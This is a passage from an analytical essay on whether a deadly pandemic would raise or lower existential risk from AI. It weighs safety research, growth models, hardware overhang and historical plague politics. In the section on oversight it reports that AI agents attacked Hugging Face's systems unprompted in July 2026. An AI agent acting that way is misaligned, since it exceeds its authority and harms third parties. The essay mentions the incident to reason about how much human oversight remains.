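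Several critics object to leaving out everyone not yet born. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that most people would never accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for a very long life, and that nobody has asked for their consent. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* point out that people also want their children to do well and the world not to end. One of them argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a small chance of immortality.

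Bostrom replies that he considers this moral view only one part of a more plausible one, and that he left the analysis of existential risk for later work. The critics are right that his tables can't settle how long humanity should wait. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk.

A pandemic does badly even if we count only people alive today. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 per cent and a pandemic kills 10 per cent of humanity first. For people alive today to have the same chance as before of surviving both, the risk from AI would have to fall to about 11 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. If research lowered the risk by one percentage point a year, that would take nine years of uninterrupted work, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would die of other causes in the meantime. Any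 argument that the delay is good on balance therefore has to rely on benefits to future generations.

### What people want the time for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers could therefore have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

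According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time to develop AI more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the companies need to slow down. All these uses require laboratories with experienced staff and computers to run the models.

Lifland thinks one or two years would not be enough. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the research, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He runs a company that would have to stop its main line of research in a pause, which is a reason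 to treat his optimism with some care. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

If Amodei is right, a two-year delay could remove much of the danger, provided researchers could use the time. On Lifland's view, the same delay would leave most of the problem unsolved, though it might still lower the risk somewhat.

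### Counting work instead of years

In the example of a two-year delay, transformative AI was five years away, and a pandemic halved the pace of AI development for four years. Suppose now that safety researchers normally do one unit of work a year. Without the pandemic they complete five units before transformative AI arrives. With it they have seven years, made up of four bad ones and three normal ones:

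| Safety work in the bad years, compared with normal | Total before arrival | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 units | −0.8 |
| 50% | 5 units | None |
| 70% | 5.8 units | +0.8 |

If safety research runs at 30 per cent of its normal rate in the four bad years, researchers do 1.2 units of work in those years and three in the normal ones, which is less than they would have done without the delay, despite having two more years. At 50 per cent, safety work slows exactly as much as work on *capabilities*, meaning what AI systems can do, and the delay adds nothing. The change in total safety work is always the number of bad years multiplied by the safety rate minus the capabilities rate, here 4 × (0.7 − 0.5) or 4 × (0.3 − 0.5). So the delay produces more safety work only if safety research slows less than capabilities research.

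These changes would affect the risk only modestly. At the 2022 paper's rate, 0.8 units changes the risk by 0.8 percentage points. If each unit instead cuts the risk by 10 per cent of its current level, the pandemic would change a 20 per cent risk on arrival to about 18.4 per cent in the good case and 21.8 per cent in the bad one.

A longer delay would not necessarily produce a larger gain. The deeper slump described earlier has ten years at a tenth of the normal pace and eight at half. If safety work slowed in the same proportion, it would still total only five units. If it stopped completely for the first ten years, the total would be four.

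The total also depends on how fully safety work recovers. If it fell by half during the four bad years of the milder slump and then returned to only 80 per cent of normal, while capabilities recovered fully, the total would be 4.4 units.

### Would safety research hold up better?

Far fewer people work on AI safety than on making AI more capable. In 2025, the researcher Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time safety workers worldwide, about 600 of them in technical research and the rest in policy and other work. The number has probably grown since. Many of the largest safety groups are in the Bay Area and London, as are many capabilities researchers, so heavy loss of life in either place could seriously harm both fields.

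If 30 per cent of people died, both fields would lose 30 per cent of their researchers on average. But small teams would be more likely to lose most of their members. A team of five would have about a 16 per cent chance of losing three or more people, assuming that deaths were independent, while a team of fifty would almost never lose thirty or more. If only one small team in the world understands a promising approach to alignment, work on it could stop even if most safety researchers survived.

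Funding for safety research might also run out sooner. Outside the AI companies, the field relies heavily on one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Much of its money comes from a Facebook co-founder's fortune, which a crash in share prices would shrink just as hospitals and hungry people needed help. Inside the companies, managers short of cash might cut safety teams before the teams whose work brings in customers. Or they might keep the safety teams, since a researcher's salary is small compared with the cost of a large training run.

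A chip shortage would slow capabilities research more than safety research, because companies make models more capable partly by training them with more computing power, whereas much safety research examines existing models. If a pandemic stopped chip production but killed few researchers, capabilities research might fall to half its normal pace while safety research continued at 80 or 90 per cent. After four years of this, researchers would have done 1.2 to 1.6 more years' worth of safety work than the same capabilities progress would normally allow. They would also have longer to study each generation of models before the next replaced it.

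However, outside researchers need the companies' permission to study those models. Some experiments also require a model's weights, which the leading companies keep secret, and others need more computing power than a university can afford. A company with too few chips might reserve them for paying customers and its own staff. Governments could require companies to keep some capacity for outside researchers, but they would have to do so during an emergency.

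AI systems that do research could favour either safety or capabilities work after a pandemic. They might keep safety work going after researchers had died. But they are easiest to use where a computer can check the result, as it can for many capabilities problems, such as making a program run faster or raising a model's test score. It is harder to score automatically whether a model's good behaviour is genuine, so people have to judge more of the evidence. If human researchers became scarcer, capabilities research might therefore be set back less than safety research.

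Safety research would probably hold up better than AI development in a pandemic that disrupted trade but killed only a few per cent of people, though the gain would be small because the delay would be short. At 10 per cent mortality, either could suffer more. At 50 per cent, safety research quite likely would, because its teams are small and its funding is concentrated. If the delay lasted decades, older researchers would also retire without passing on everything they knew.

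### Why a chosen slowdown would be worth more

A company or government that slows AI down on purpose can keep safety researchers employed, give them more computing power, and choose when to slow down. The timing matters a great deal in Bostrom's more detailed model. He expects only moderate safety progress until AGI exists, because researchers have to work on weaker systems that may be built differently. Once they have AGI, they can examine and test it, and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

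In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible, then by 25 per cent over the following year. This cuts the risk by almost half in about sixteen months. Before AGI, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, so the same period cuts it by less than 7 per cent, and cutting it by almost half would take nearly thirteen years. Bostrom assumed these rates, but it is plausible that the risk would fall faster once AGI is possible. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models, some of that faster progress may already be available, and a delay now would be worth more than one in 2023.

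A pandemic would come at a random time. If it came just after a company had built AGI, when a pause would be most useful, the sick and the bereaved would have strong reasons to demand that the company use the system to find a cure. In Bostrom's model, doubling the death rate from the moment AGI becomes possible also shortens the best pause. In one case with a starting risk of 80 per cent, it falls from 2.2 years to 1.3. A severe pandemic could raise death rates by far more than that, but only temporarily, whereas the model assumes a permanent increase.

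Developers can also shorten or extend a chosen pause depending on how safe the system appears to be. Bostrom models this with imperfect safety tests, which more dangerous systems fail more often. In one scenario, using the results to decide when to launch lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. A delay caused by a pandemic would end when factories reopened and investors returned, whether or not anyone had solved the alignment problem.

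Still, an imposed delay has the advantage that nobody has to agree to it. Bostrom lists many ways a deliberate pause could fail. Countries might cheat on an agreement, companies might move to places with weaker rules, and military projects might continue under an exemption. A shortage of parts would idle a chip factory under any government. But this advantage holds only if the pandemic slows every serious competitor. If it spares one country, that country may take the lead, and AI may be delayed less than the damage elsewhere would suggest.

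### Fewer people watching the systems already in use

If new AI were delayed, companies would keep using the AI they already have, and people would live with its faults for longer. Employers short of staff would have good reason to give it more work. Suppose each engineer at a company now supervises ten AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. If a pandemic killed 30 per cent of the engineers and the company added 20 per cent more agents to fill the gaps, each surviving engineer would supervise about seventeen.

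In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic harm within 6 to 12 months. A pandemic that slowed capabilities research would delay those abilities, but it would also leave fewer people to notice an attack and repair the damage.

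More incidents might teach researchers something, and some might frighten governments into acting. But investigating incidents takes skilled people, who would be scarce. In the calculation above, any time safety staff spent containing existing systems would reduce the time for research on future ones by the same amount.

### Hardware overhang

A delay might also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities if computing power built up while AI development was paused. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that cheap computing power would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small ones without safety teams. More competitors would make the race harder to restrain and harder for inspectors to monitor. Bostrom lists this build-up, called an overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire, and notes that people would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker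 systems first.

The main objection is that AI companies pay for much of the progress in AI chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to build new factories, and computing power would grow more slowly too. The 2022 paper also concedes that developing AI faster to prevent an overhang could easily raise the total risk, because it leaves less time for alignment.

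The objection is especially strong for a pandemic because chip production is what it seems most likely to disrupt. A ban on training large models could leave chip factories running, but a severe pandemic probably would not. Any overhang would have to come from another source, such as better methods that researchers developed on small models while data centres stood idle for lack of customers. Suppose methods normally become twice as efficient each year and the pandemic halves the pace of research. After four years, the same chips could do four times as much as before. A company that then restarted large training runs could make in one step the progress that would normally have taken several.

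If companies kept training new models during the slump, even slowly, they would use the improvements as they came, so little would be left over for a jump. A dangerous overhang therefore requires a slump in which research continues but large training runs stop. A financial crash could cause this more easily than a pandemic that killed a large share of researchers.

### Work that needs calendar time

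Some preparation takes years however many people work on it, so even an unproductive delay could help with it. Testing whether an AI system behaves well over five years of use takes five years. Inspectors need experience to become good at their jobs, and courts have to wait for cases. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, seven years after the United Nations General Assembly unanimously called for such an agreement, and more diplomats might not have finished it sooner.

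Suppose a quarter of useful safety progress depends only on time passing and the rest on how much work people do. In the case where safety work falls to 30 per cent, the total would be 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 4.2, or 4.9 units, almost as much as the five units without a pandemic. If more than about 29 per cent of progress depended only on time, the delay would bring a gain even in that case.

The true share is unknown, and it is probably higher for laws and treaties than for technical research. But time only helps institutions if someone collects the five years of data and diplomats keep meeting. Governments dealing with mass deaths and rationing food might put AI aside for most of the delay, and negotiations would then restart when AI development did.

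## Whether a poorer world would take more risks with AI

Testing an AI system for another six months costs money and delays any income or cures it would have produced. People who had lost much of their income might be less willing to wait, so a pandemic could make AI more dangerous even if it gave researchers more time. Some economists describe safety as a luxury, meaning people give up a larger share of their income for it as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, that poor people have to concentrate on making a living, while richer people start to care about the environment and risks to life.

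### How risk could rise and then fall with income

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) turns this idea into a model. The model centres on the *hazard rate*, the yearly chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). If the hazard rate stays fixed at any level above zero, X grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A long future is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

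Technology determines the most that society could consume, A. A planner chooses what fraction x of it people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. The hazard rate is then

δ = k · A^α · x^β

Here k is a constant, α is how quickly new technology adds danger, and β is how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and put all the proceeds of growth into safety would become safer.

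The planner's choice depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and each new technology raises the hazard rate. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have a better future to protect, so at some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate then falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting.

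Risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk *Kuznets curve*, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality does the same as countries develop. In their illustrative simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard rate is now 0.1 per cent a year and begins to fall around 2049. The chance of avoiding catastrophe from today onwards is 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year setback lowers it by about 0.6 points, because people live through ten dangerous years again.

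A temporary loss works differently. Suppose A falls by 30 per cent for a few years and then returns to its old path. If the planner has not yet started paying for safety, the simulation's hazard rate also falls by 30 per cent while the loss lasts, because society has less of the technology that creates the danger. Once the planner is paying for safety, the same loss would raise the hazard rate by about 7 per cent, because the planner would cut safety spending by more than enough to cancel that benefit. The simulation places today's world in the earlier period, so it implies that a short slump would slightly reduce the danger.

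But A stands for both what people can afford and what they know how to build, and a pandemic would affect these differently. Survivors could be poorer but still have the designs for nuclear weapons and the weights of existing AI models. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum essay on an earlier version of the model, suggests that knowledge alone may do little harm, since a society could know how to make advanced AI and never build it. If so, a world that could afford fewer data centres would be somewhat safer, at least while the shortage lasted.

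### Whether the result applies to AI

The argument for faster growth is strongest for state risk, because a society gains by getting through a dangerous period quickly. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. They let the hazard rate also depend on the pace of technological progress, raised to a power ζ. Leaving the planner out for now, halving the pace doubles the time needed to reach any given level of technology and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(−ζ), so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(1−ζ):

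- If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk however fast it arrives, and slowing down changes nothing.
- If ζ is 2, rushing adds a lot of danger, and halving the pace halves the total risk.
- If ζ is 0.5, halving the pace raises the total risk by about 41 per cent.

With a planner, these results favour speed more, because faster progress prompts the planner to spend more on safety at each moment. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is always more than 1 when γ is greater than 1. However, in the model, one safety measure can protect against many simultaneous experiments at no extra cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must have. AI safety involves both kinds of cost, because any company can use a published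 alignment method but every new model needs its own tests.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, faster growth raises transition risk if danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be moderate, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. The blog's conclusion that slowing technology usually makes civilisation less safe goes further than the 2024 paper, which explicitly doesn't oppose regulating risky technologies and concerns changes in the pace of all technology together.

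AI mostly resembles a transition risk. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also includes state risk from AI, because a model can cause harm for as long as it is in use.

So the paper's case for speed applies to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI systems already in use, but only weakly to the creation of much more capable AI. There, ζ may well be above 1, since a company that rushes from one model to the next has less time to find each one's flaws. The link between wealth and safety applies better, since a poorer society may spend less on making much more capable AI safe, whenever it is created.

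In Gan's own scenario, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops new models on the original schedule but with a later start. The risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose all the value of the AI services they would have had in the first two years, and 13 per cent of the value over the full five years. These figures rest on one forecasting group's judgements. A country short of doctors and engineers would find two years without AI services much harder to accept than a rich country with a full workforce.

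A pandemic could also make the plan less effective. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples each year. A company that starts a year late can therefore repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for other uses, including more safety research. If the pandemic stopped chip production during that year, the company would still need half.

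### How much danger people would accept for growth

The economist Charles Jones has asked directly how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the wealth AI might bring. In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but also carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. The decision depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption:

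v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c))

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the wellbeing it provides, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more of it. Jones estimates that, for an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Society should keep using AI as long as the yearly risk multiplied by v is no greater than the growth rate. If growth is 10 per cent and v is 6, the highest yearly risk worth taking is about 1.7 per cent.

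Suppose a pandemic cuts consumption per person by 30 per cent, from 1 to 0.7 in units of today's American average. With u = 7 − 1/c, which corresponds to γ = 2, v is 7c − 1 and falls from 6 to 3.9. With u = 6 + ln c, which corresponds to γ = 1, v is 6 + ln c and falls only to about 5.6. Applying Jones's rule to both societies gives:

| Utility | Starting consumption | Highest yearly risk worth taking at the start | Total risk accepted at 1% a year | Total risk accepted at 2% a year |
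|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − 1/c | 1 | 1.7% | 4.4% | None |
| 7 − 1/c | 0.7 | 2.6% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| 6 + ln c | 1 | 1.7% | 33% | None |
| 6 + ln c | 0.7 | 1.8% | 35% | None |

With the more curved utility function and a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the richer society doesn't use AI, while the poorer one uses it for about two years and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, both societies stop once consumption reaches 1.57. The poorer society has further to grow to reach that level, so it runs the risk for about eight years, compared with four and a half for the richer one. With logarithmic utility, the loss of income makes little difference, although both societies accept very large risks when the yearly risk is 1 per cent.

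These numbers are illustrative. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up", and the effect of poverty depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Many macroeconomists use values of γ between 1 and 2, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to quite large. In the curved case, the accepted risk rises by 3.4 percentage points, about four times the 0.8 points that extra safety research gained in the better case of the four-year slump.

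Like Bostrom, Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would help them live longer. This could apply to survivors who feared another wave of disease, even if their incomes had recovered.

Income makes less difference in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If policymakers value a life at $5 million instead of $10 million, as a poorer society might, the best share falls to 8.3 per cent. The remaining risk rises only to 0.78 per cent, because the first part of the budget achieves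 most of the reduction.

### Would survivors be poorer?

All of this assumes that consumption per person falls, but it could rise, because fewer people would share the same buildings, machines and land. Suppose workers earn two-thirds of national income and the owners of capital and land earn the rest, as in a standard textbook model. If a pandemic kills the same fraction m of workers and non-workers, and nothing else changes, output per survivor rises by a factor of (1 − m)^(−1/3). Survivors become poorer only if production also becomes less efficient, for example because factories lack parts or nobody knows how to run an important machine.

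| Share of people killed | Rise in income per head if efficiency holds | Loss of efficiency that cancels the rise | Loss of efficiency that cuts income by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 4% | 3% | 32% |
| 30% | 13% | 11% | 38% |
| 50% | 26% | 21% | 44% |

The evidence from the Black Death only partly fits this picture. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), a reconstruction of national accounts by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, puts English income per head about 40 per cent higher in 1400 than in 1348. On most estimates, an English labourer's real daily wage roughly doubled by the mid-fifteenth century. Annual incomes may have risen less if people worked fewer days a year, a number historians have had to guess.

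*The Rise and Fall of Spain* (Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura, 2013) estimates that Spanish income per head fell by roughly 15 per cent between 1348 and 1400. Spain had plenty of land and few people even before the plague, so survivors gained little from having more land each, while the loss of population damaged towns and trade. A modern economy resembles Spain's in this respect, because its income depends far more on specialised workers and long supply chains than on farmland per person.

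The influenza of 1918 left most countries poorer for a while. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng, 2020) estimates that it killed 2.1 per cent of the world's population and reduced income per head by about 6 per cent and consumption by about 8 per cent in a typical country. These figures are uncertain because it is hard to separate the losses from those caused by the First World War. If consumption fell by 8 per cent in the curved version of Jones's model, the highest acceptable yearly risk would rise only from 1.7 to 1.8 per cent.

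Studies within single countries have more mixed results. In Sweden, Martin Karlsson, Therese Nilsson and Stefan Pichler (2014) found that the influenza had no clear effect on earnings but sent more people to poorhouses and appeared to reduce returns on capital. In the United States, Elizabeth Brainerd and Mark Siegler (2003) found that states with more influenza deaths had faster growth in income per head during the 1920s, though some of that growth was probably recovery from a deeper slump. The apparent fall in Sweden's returns on capital matters because AI development depends on investors, who could lose money even while wages rose.

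Covid-19 caused a much larger loss of income per death than the 1918 pandemic. Jones puts the American loss at nearly 4 per cent of national income, at a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. That is about 13 per cent of income for each percentage point of mortality, compared with about 3 per cent in 1918. We would expect this if safety is a luxury, since people in 2020 could better afford to stay at home. But they could also work from home, and governments closed businesses for longer, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

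A pandemic that killed a few per cent of people would probably make survivors several per cent poorer for a few years. With deaths of 10 to 50 per cent, incomes would very likely fall sharply at first, because no modern industry has had to replace so many specialists at once. Whether incomes later rose above their old level would depend on how quickly survivors rebuilt supply chains. If deaths were near 50 per cent, a 30 per cent loss of income lasting a decade is plausible, though there is no direct historical evidence for it. At 90 per cent, survivors would have more land and machinery per person than they could use, but most would still be poor.

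### Planners, rivals and deadlines

The main weakness of the growth models is that they assume a rational planner makes the decisions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if policy is far from the best available, faster growth may reduce risk less than they calculate, or even increase it. In one of their examples, safety improves with time alone, through tools and policies that don't depend on economic growth, and speeding up technology can make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain. A delay would then be valuable, but only if the pandemic didn't also hold back those tools and policies.

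Actual spending on AI safety is far below what a planner would choose. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones also points out in his paper that AI companies impose much of the risk on other people, who have no say in the companies' decisions. If governments ignore the calculation when they are rich, becoming poorer may not change their behaviour as the calculation predicts.

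Rivalry may matter more than income. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argues that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or overtaken, however rich they are. AI development fits that description well. The companies building the most capable systems are mostly in the United States, one of the richest countries, and they say they are rushing largely because of competitors. Only rich countries can afford to build such systems, so their example doesn't disprove the luxury argument, but it shows that wealth alone isn't enough to make people careful.

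According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the view that today's high risk is temporary. But he objects that the 2020 version of the model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids this criticism because its hazard rate depends directly on technology. The newer model does answer the point about technology, but risk still falls only if someone chooses to pay for safety.

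The simulated hazard rate doesn't start to fall until around 2049, and then falls over many decades. If transformative AI is only a few years away, economic growth has little time to make anyone more careful before it arrives, so losing a few years of growth would make little difference to how much risk people take. A sudden loss of 30 per cent of income just before the most dangerous step could still matter a great deal, especially if it changed who controlled the technology.

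## Whether a more authoritarian and hostile world would handle AI worse

Some people expect a pandemic to raise the risk from AI because they think mass death would make governments more authoritarian or more hostile to one another, and that such governments would handle AI worse.

Suppose a pandemic raises from 30 to 50 per cent the chance that harsh, mutually hostile governments oversee the creation of transformative AI. Suppose also that the chance of existential catastrophe is 30 per cent under such governments and 15 per cent otherwise. The overall risk then rises by 3 percentage points (0.2 × 0.15). These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the increase is close to zero if the pandemic barely changes the chance of such governments, or if catastrophe is about as likely under them as otherwise.

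### How Germans voted after the 1918 influenza

German democracy collapsed fifteen years after the influenza. In *Pandemics Change Cities*, a preliminary report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Blickle (2020) found that German cities with more influenza deaths spent less per head over the next decade, especially on services for young people, and gave extremist parties a larger share of the vote in 1932 and 1933. The blogger himaginary (2020), in *How Spanish flu led to voter extremism in Germany 1918 1933*, quotes the finding that the Nazi vote share was up to 3 per cent higher where the share of people killed was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much cities typically differ). The result held after Blickle allowed for religion, unemployment and earlier right-wing voting.

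Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 362 constituencies through 14 elections from 1893 to 1933 and compared how voting changed after 1918 in places with many influenza deaths and places with few. Both groups had followed similar trends until 1912, but the harder-hit constituencies moved left in January 1919 and stayed there until 1933. The left's vote share was 2.1 percentage points higher in a constituency at the 75th percentile of mortality than in one at the 25th, mostly at the expense of the right, and extremist parties did not gain. They think this is probably because the influenza made voters care more about public health and reward parties with a record of supporting it.

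Their evidence is stronger because they compare each constituency with its own past and because the change came soon after the deaths. Blickle's correlation spans more than a decade that included hyperinflation and the start of the Great Depression. The election results of the early 1930s also have other explanations, such as the cuts in public spending that Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues link to Nazi success.

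But a shift to the left can end in dictatorship. Bauernschuster and colleagues cite research on Italy in which influenza deaths increased the Socialist vote, and fear of socialism then helped the Fascists. They also cite a study in which hard-hit Italian voters turned directly to extremists. The same disease therefore had different political effects in Germany and Italy, and it killed only about 6 in every 1,000 people in Germany.

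### Plague, forced labour and self-government

The Black Death is a better guide to politics after enormous loss of life. Gingerich and Vogler (2021), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, argue that its political effects depended on how many workers died. Where deaths were moderate, lords could keep wages low by agreeing not to hire each other's peasants and by punishing those who ran away. Where deaths were very high, a lord whose crops were rotting had a strong reason to break that agreement, and peasants gained much more by leaving. Serfdom became too expensive to enforce, and free workers and townspeople later demanded a say in local government.

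They tested this in German-speaking Europe, where plague devastated much of the west and south-west but left many eastern towns almost untouched. Among 325 towns, those closer to severe outbreaks were more likely to introduce local elections between 1300 and 1500. Nearly four centuries later, the harder-hit areas gave less support to Germany's Conservative Party, which opposed popular democracy. The difference lasted into the 1930s. A one-standard-deviation increase in plague exposure was associated with a Nazi vote share 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points lower in 1930 and 3.4 to 8.8 points lower in July 1932, when the party won about 37 per cent nationally.

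One problem is that exposure to plague fell from west to east, and western and eastern Germany differed in many other ways. Gingerich and Vogler get similar results for the 1871 election after allowing for Prussian rule and the share of Catholics. But their result for town elections becomes less certain when they allow for geography and other differences, which they have enough data to do for only 86 towns.

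Bosshart and Dittmar (2022), in *Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence*, give more weight to politics before the plague. In their account, the plague moved income towards cities, and feudal lords tried to recover money and power. Self-governing cities developed in the politically fragmented west, while cities declined in the east, where lords were already powerful. If this is right, a pandemic would probably widen existing political differences instead of pushing every country in the same direction.

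Even where workers eventually gained from the Black Death, governments often responded with coercion at first. In 1349, England's government ordered workers to accept the wages they had earned before the plague, and Parliament strengthened the rule in 1351. Self-government took generations to develop. If a pandemic delayed transformative AI by ten or twenty years, AI would probably arrive during the coercive period.

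AI could also prevent the gains. Plague survivors had bargaining power because lords had nobody else to bring in the harvest. A government or company that could replace missing workers with AI would have much less reason to bargain with the survivors.

Gingerich and Vogler don't expect such effects from a pandemic like the 1918 influenza or Covid-19, which killed too few people to transform the labour market. The disease would have to kill a large share of working-age adults, so the lesson applies mainly to pandemics that kill 10 to 50 per cent of humanity.

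### Blame and persecution

During the plague, Christians in many towns accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, compared plague deaths and attacks on Jews across cities. Scapegoating made persecution more likely overall, but cities with higher mortality were less likely to persecute. They suggest this is because survivors of a very severe shock have more to lose by attacking a minority whose work they depend on.

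If the findings of *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* apply to countries, trade might restrain hostility after a pandemic. The United States and China both rely on chips made in Taiwan, for example, and each buys goods from the other that it would struggle to replace. But a pandemic that closed borders would interrupt that trade, and each government might decide never to depend on the other again.

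Hostility would also depend on whom people blamed. In April 2020 Australia called for an international inquiry into the origin of Covid-19. The next month China put tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity and many people believed a rival country had created it, the consequences could be far worse than a trade dispute.

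### Emergency powers and trust

Many governments used Covid-19 as an excuse to restrict freedom. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported in October 2020 that democracy and human rights had worsened in 80 countries since the outbreak began. Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021) studied 144 countries and found no sign that violations of democratic standards were associated with fewer Covid-19 deaths, so public health is a poor excuse for them. But Freedom House's global ratings had been falling for more than a decade before the pandemic, so some of the decline in 2020 would probably have happened anyway.

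Frightened people may accept such restrictions. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed people in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. People at greater risk from the disease were more willing to give up civil liberties. Average willingness fell as the pandemic went on, then levelled off. That could mean people become less authoritarian once the danger passes, but a government that gained new powers during the worst months might keep them.

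Some researchers think disease and insecurity make whole societies more authoritarian. Damian Murray and colleagues (2013) reported that authoritarian attitudes and governments are more common where infectious disease is more common. But neighbouring societies tend to resemble each other in both respects, and when Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2018) allowed for this and for shared ancestry, the association was weak or absent. In American surveys, Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner (1997) found that threat mainly brings out authoritarian attitudes in people already inclined towards them. A pandemic could therefore divide a population without making most of it more authoritarian.

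Loss of trust could matter as much, because agreements to limit AI require people and governments to trust one another. Arnstein Aassve and colleagues (2021) used surveys of Americans descended from immigrants to estimate how the 1918 influenza had affected trust in their ancestors' countries. One additional death per thousand people lowered the share who trusted others by about 1.4 percentage points. We can't extend that estimate to a much deadlier pandemic, because at 100 deaths per thousand it would imply an impossible fall of 140 points.

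Cevat Giray Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka (2020) found that people who lived through epidemics between the ages of 18 and 25 later had less confidence in elections and governments. Confidence was about 5 to 7 percentage points lower among those with the highest exposure. Long after an epidemic, many people could therefore still distrust a government that negotiates an AI treaty.

### Would countries fight?

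The evidence on disasters and war is mixed too. Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts (2008) found that natural disasters raised the risk of violent civil conflict between 1950 and 2000. Rune Slettebak (2012) found the opposite for storms, floods and other climate-related disasters. Neither study covers wars between great powers, which would matter most for AI.

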